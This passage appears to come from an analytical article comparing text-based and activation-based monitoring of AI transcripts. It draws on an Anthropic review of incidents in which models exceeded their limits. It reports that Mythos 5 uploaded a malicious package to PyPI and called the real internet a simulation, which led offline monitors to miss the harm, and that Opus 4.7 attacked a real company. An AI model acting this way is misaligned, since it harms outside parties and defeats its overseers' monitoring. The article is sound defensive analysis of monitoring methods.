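The four incidents comprised seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four separate runs. That is about one run for every 69 million transcripts searched. Applied to all the transcripts searched, Goodfire's reported false-positive rate would produce about 26 million false alarms, nearly three times the number of transcripts the first scan flagged. The comparison is loose, because the scan looked for internet access, which is much easier to detect than malice. By checking for that visible clue, the scan removed 98 per cent of the transcripts from further reading without using activations.

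The search found the four known incidents again, which shows that it could recognise similar cases. Its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other cases the 481 million transcripts contain. The scan could also miss harmful behaviour that leaves no sign of internet access, such as test tampering. The failure in the July review came from the choice of transcripts to search. An activation log would have the same weakness if some systems never wrote to it.

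According to Anthropic, the search itself used text, and researchers turned to activations afterwards to try to explain the incidents. They used natural language autoencoders and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. This is a similarity comparison, but it compares activations with words instead of earlier sessions. The results weakly suggested that some of Claude Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. The researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because they have more experience interpreting them.

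The investigation did find recurring behaviour. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. An internal research model concluded it was working on a copy of the entire internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic describes two recurring problems of varying severity, biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Researchers established this mainly by reading the transcripts, questioning the models and rerunning edited versions of the sessions. They had only a few incidents to compare, and this method would not be practical for thousands.

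The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, which was an even simpler link between the incidents. A developer can group alarms by customer, test environment or software version before comparing any vectors.

### Where activations could improve on text

Text methods can also find patterns nobody has named in advance. In Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a language model summarises each conversation, software groups the summaries by their text embeddings, and a language model names the groups. Anthropic reported that Clio found a network of automated accounts writing spam to influence search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio also revealed recurring false alarms, including some triggered by questions about combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. It leaves out small groups to protect privacy, so as designed it would tend to hide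 rare behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, a later tool, LASER, combines simple classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

Gao gives a theoretical reason why it is hard for activations to outperform text. An activation is a fixed function of the model's weights and the tokens it has processed, so it contains no information about future behaviour beyond what is in those tokens. A reader with unlimited ability and complete input could do at least as well from the text. Actual readers have limited ability and may not have the system prompt or the hidden reasoning. Activations can still help by making the relevant information easier to extract or extractable with less computation.

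The stronger argument for activation probes is that they are cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers of a model's text can add more than 20 per cent to the cost of running it. If 481 million transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens each, a language model would have to read 4.8 trillion tokens to review them all. Anthropic avoided most of that work by searching for web addresses, but no comparable string identifies recklessness or the weakening of a test. Activation probes could scan for such behaviour first, as they already do at OpenAI, and a language model could then read what they flag.

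Activations might also help where a transcript is misleading. Anthropic tested several newer monitors on its incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but the offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. They classified the model's actions as harming nobody because it claimed to be in a simulation. A detector that responded to the model's internal state could, in principle, avoid this error.

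The evidence from the same incident is not strong enough to show that it would. Anthropic's interpretability results were weak, and if the model's internal state largely agreed with its claim, a search of activations would give the same wrong answer. There may also be a text-only remedy. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so in about 1 per cent of its reasoning during the incident. An offline monitor that judged the tool outputs before reading the model's account of them might have raised the alarm.
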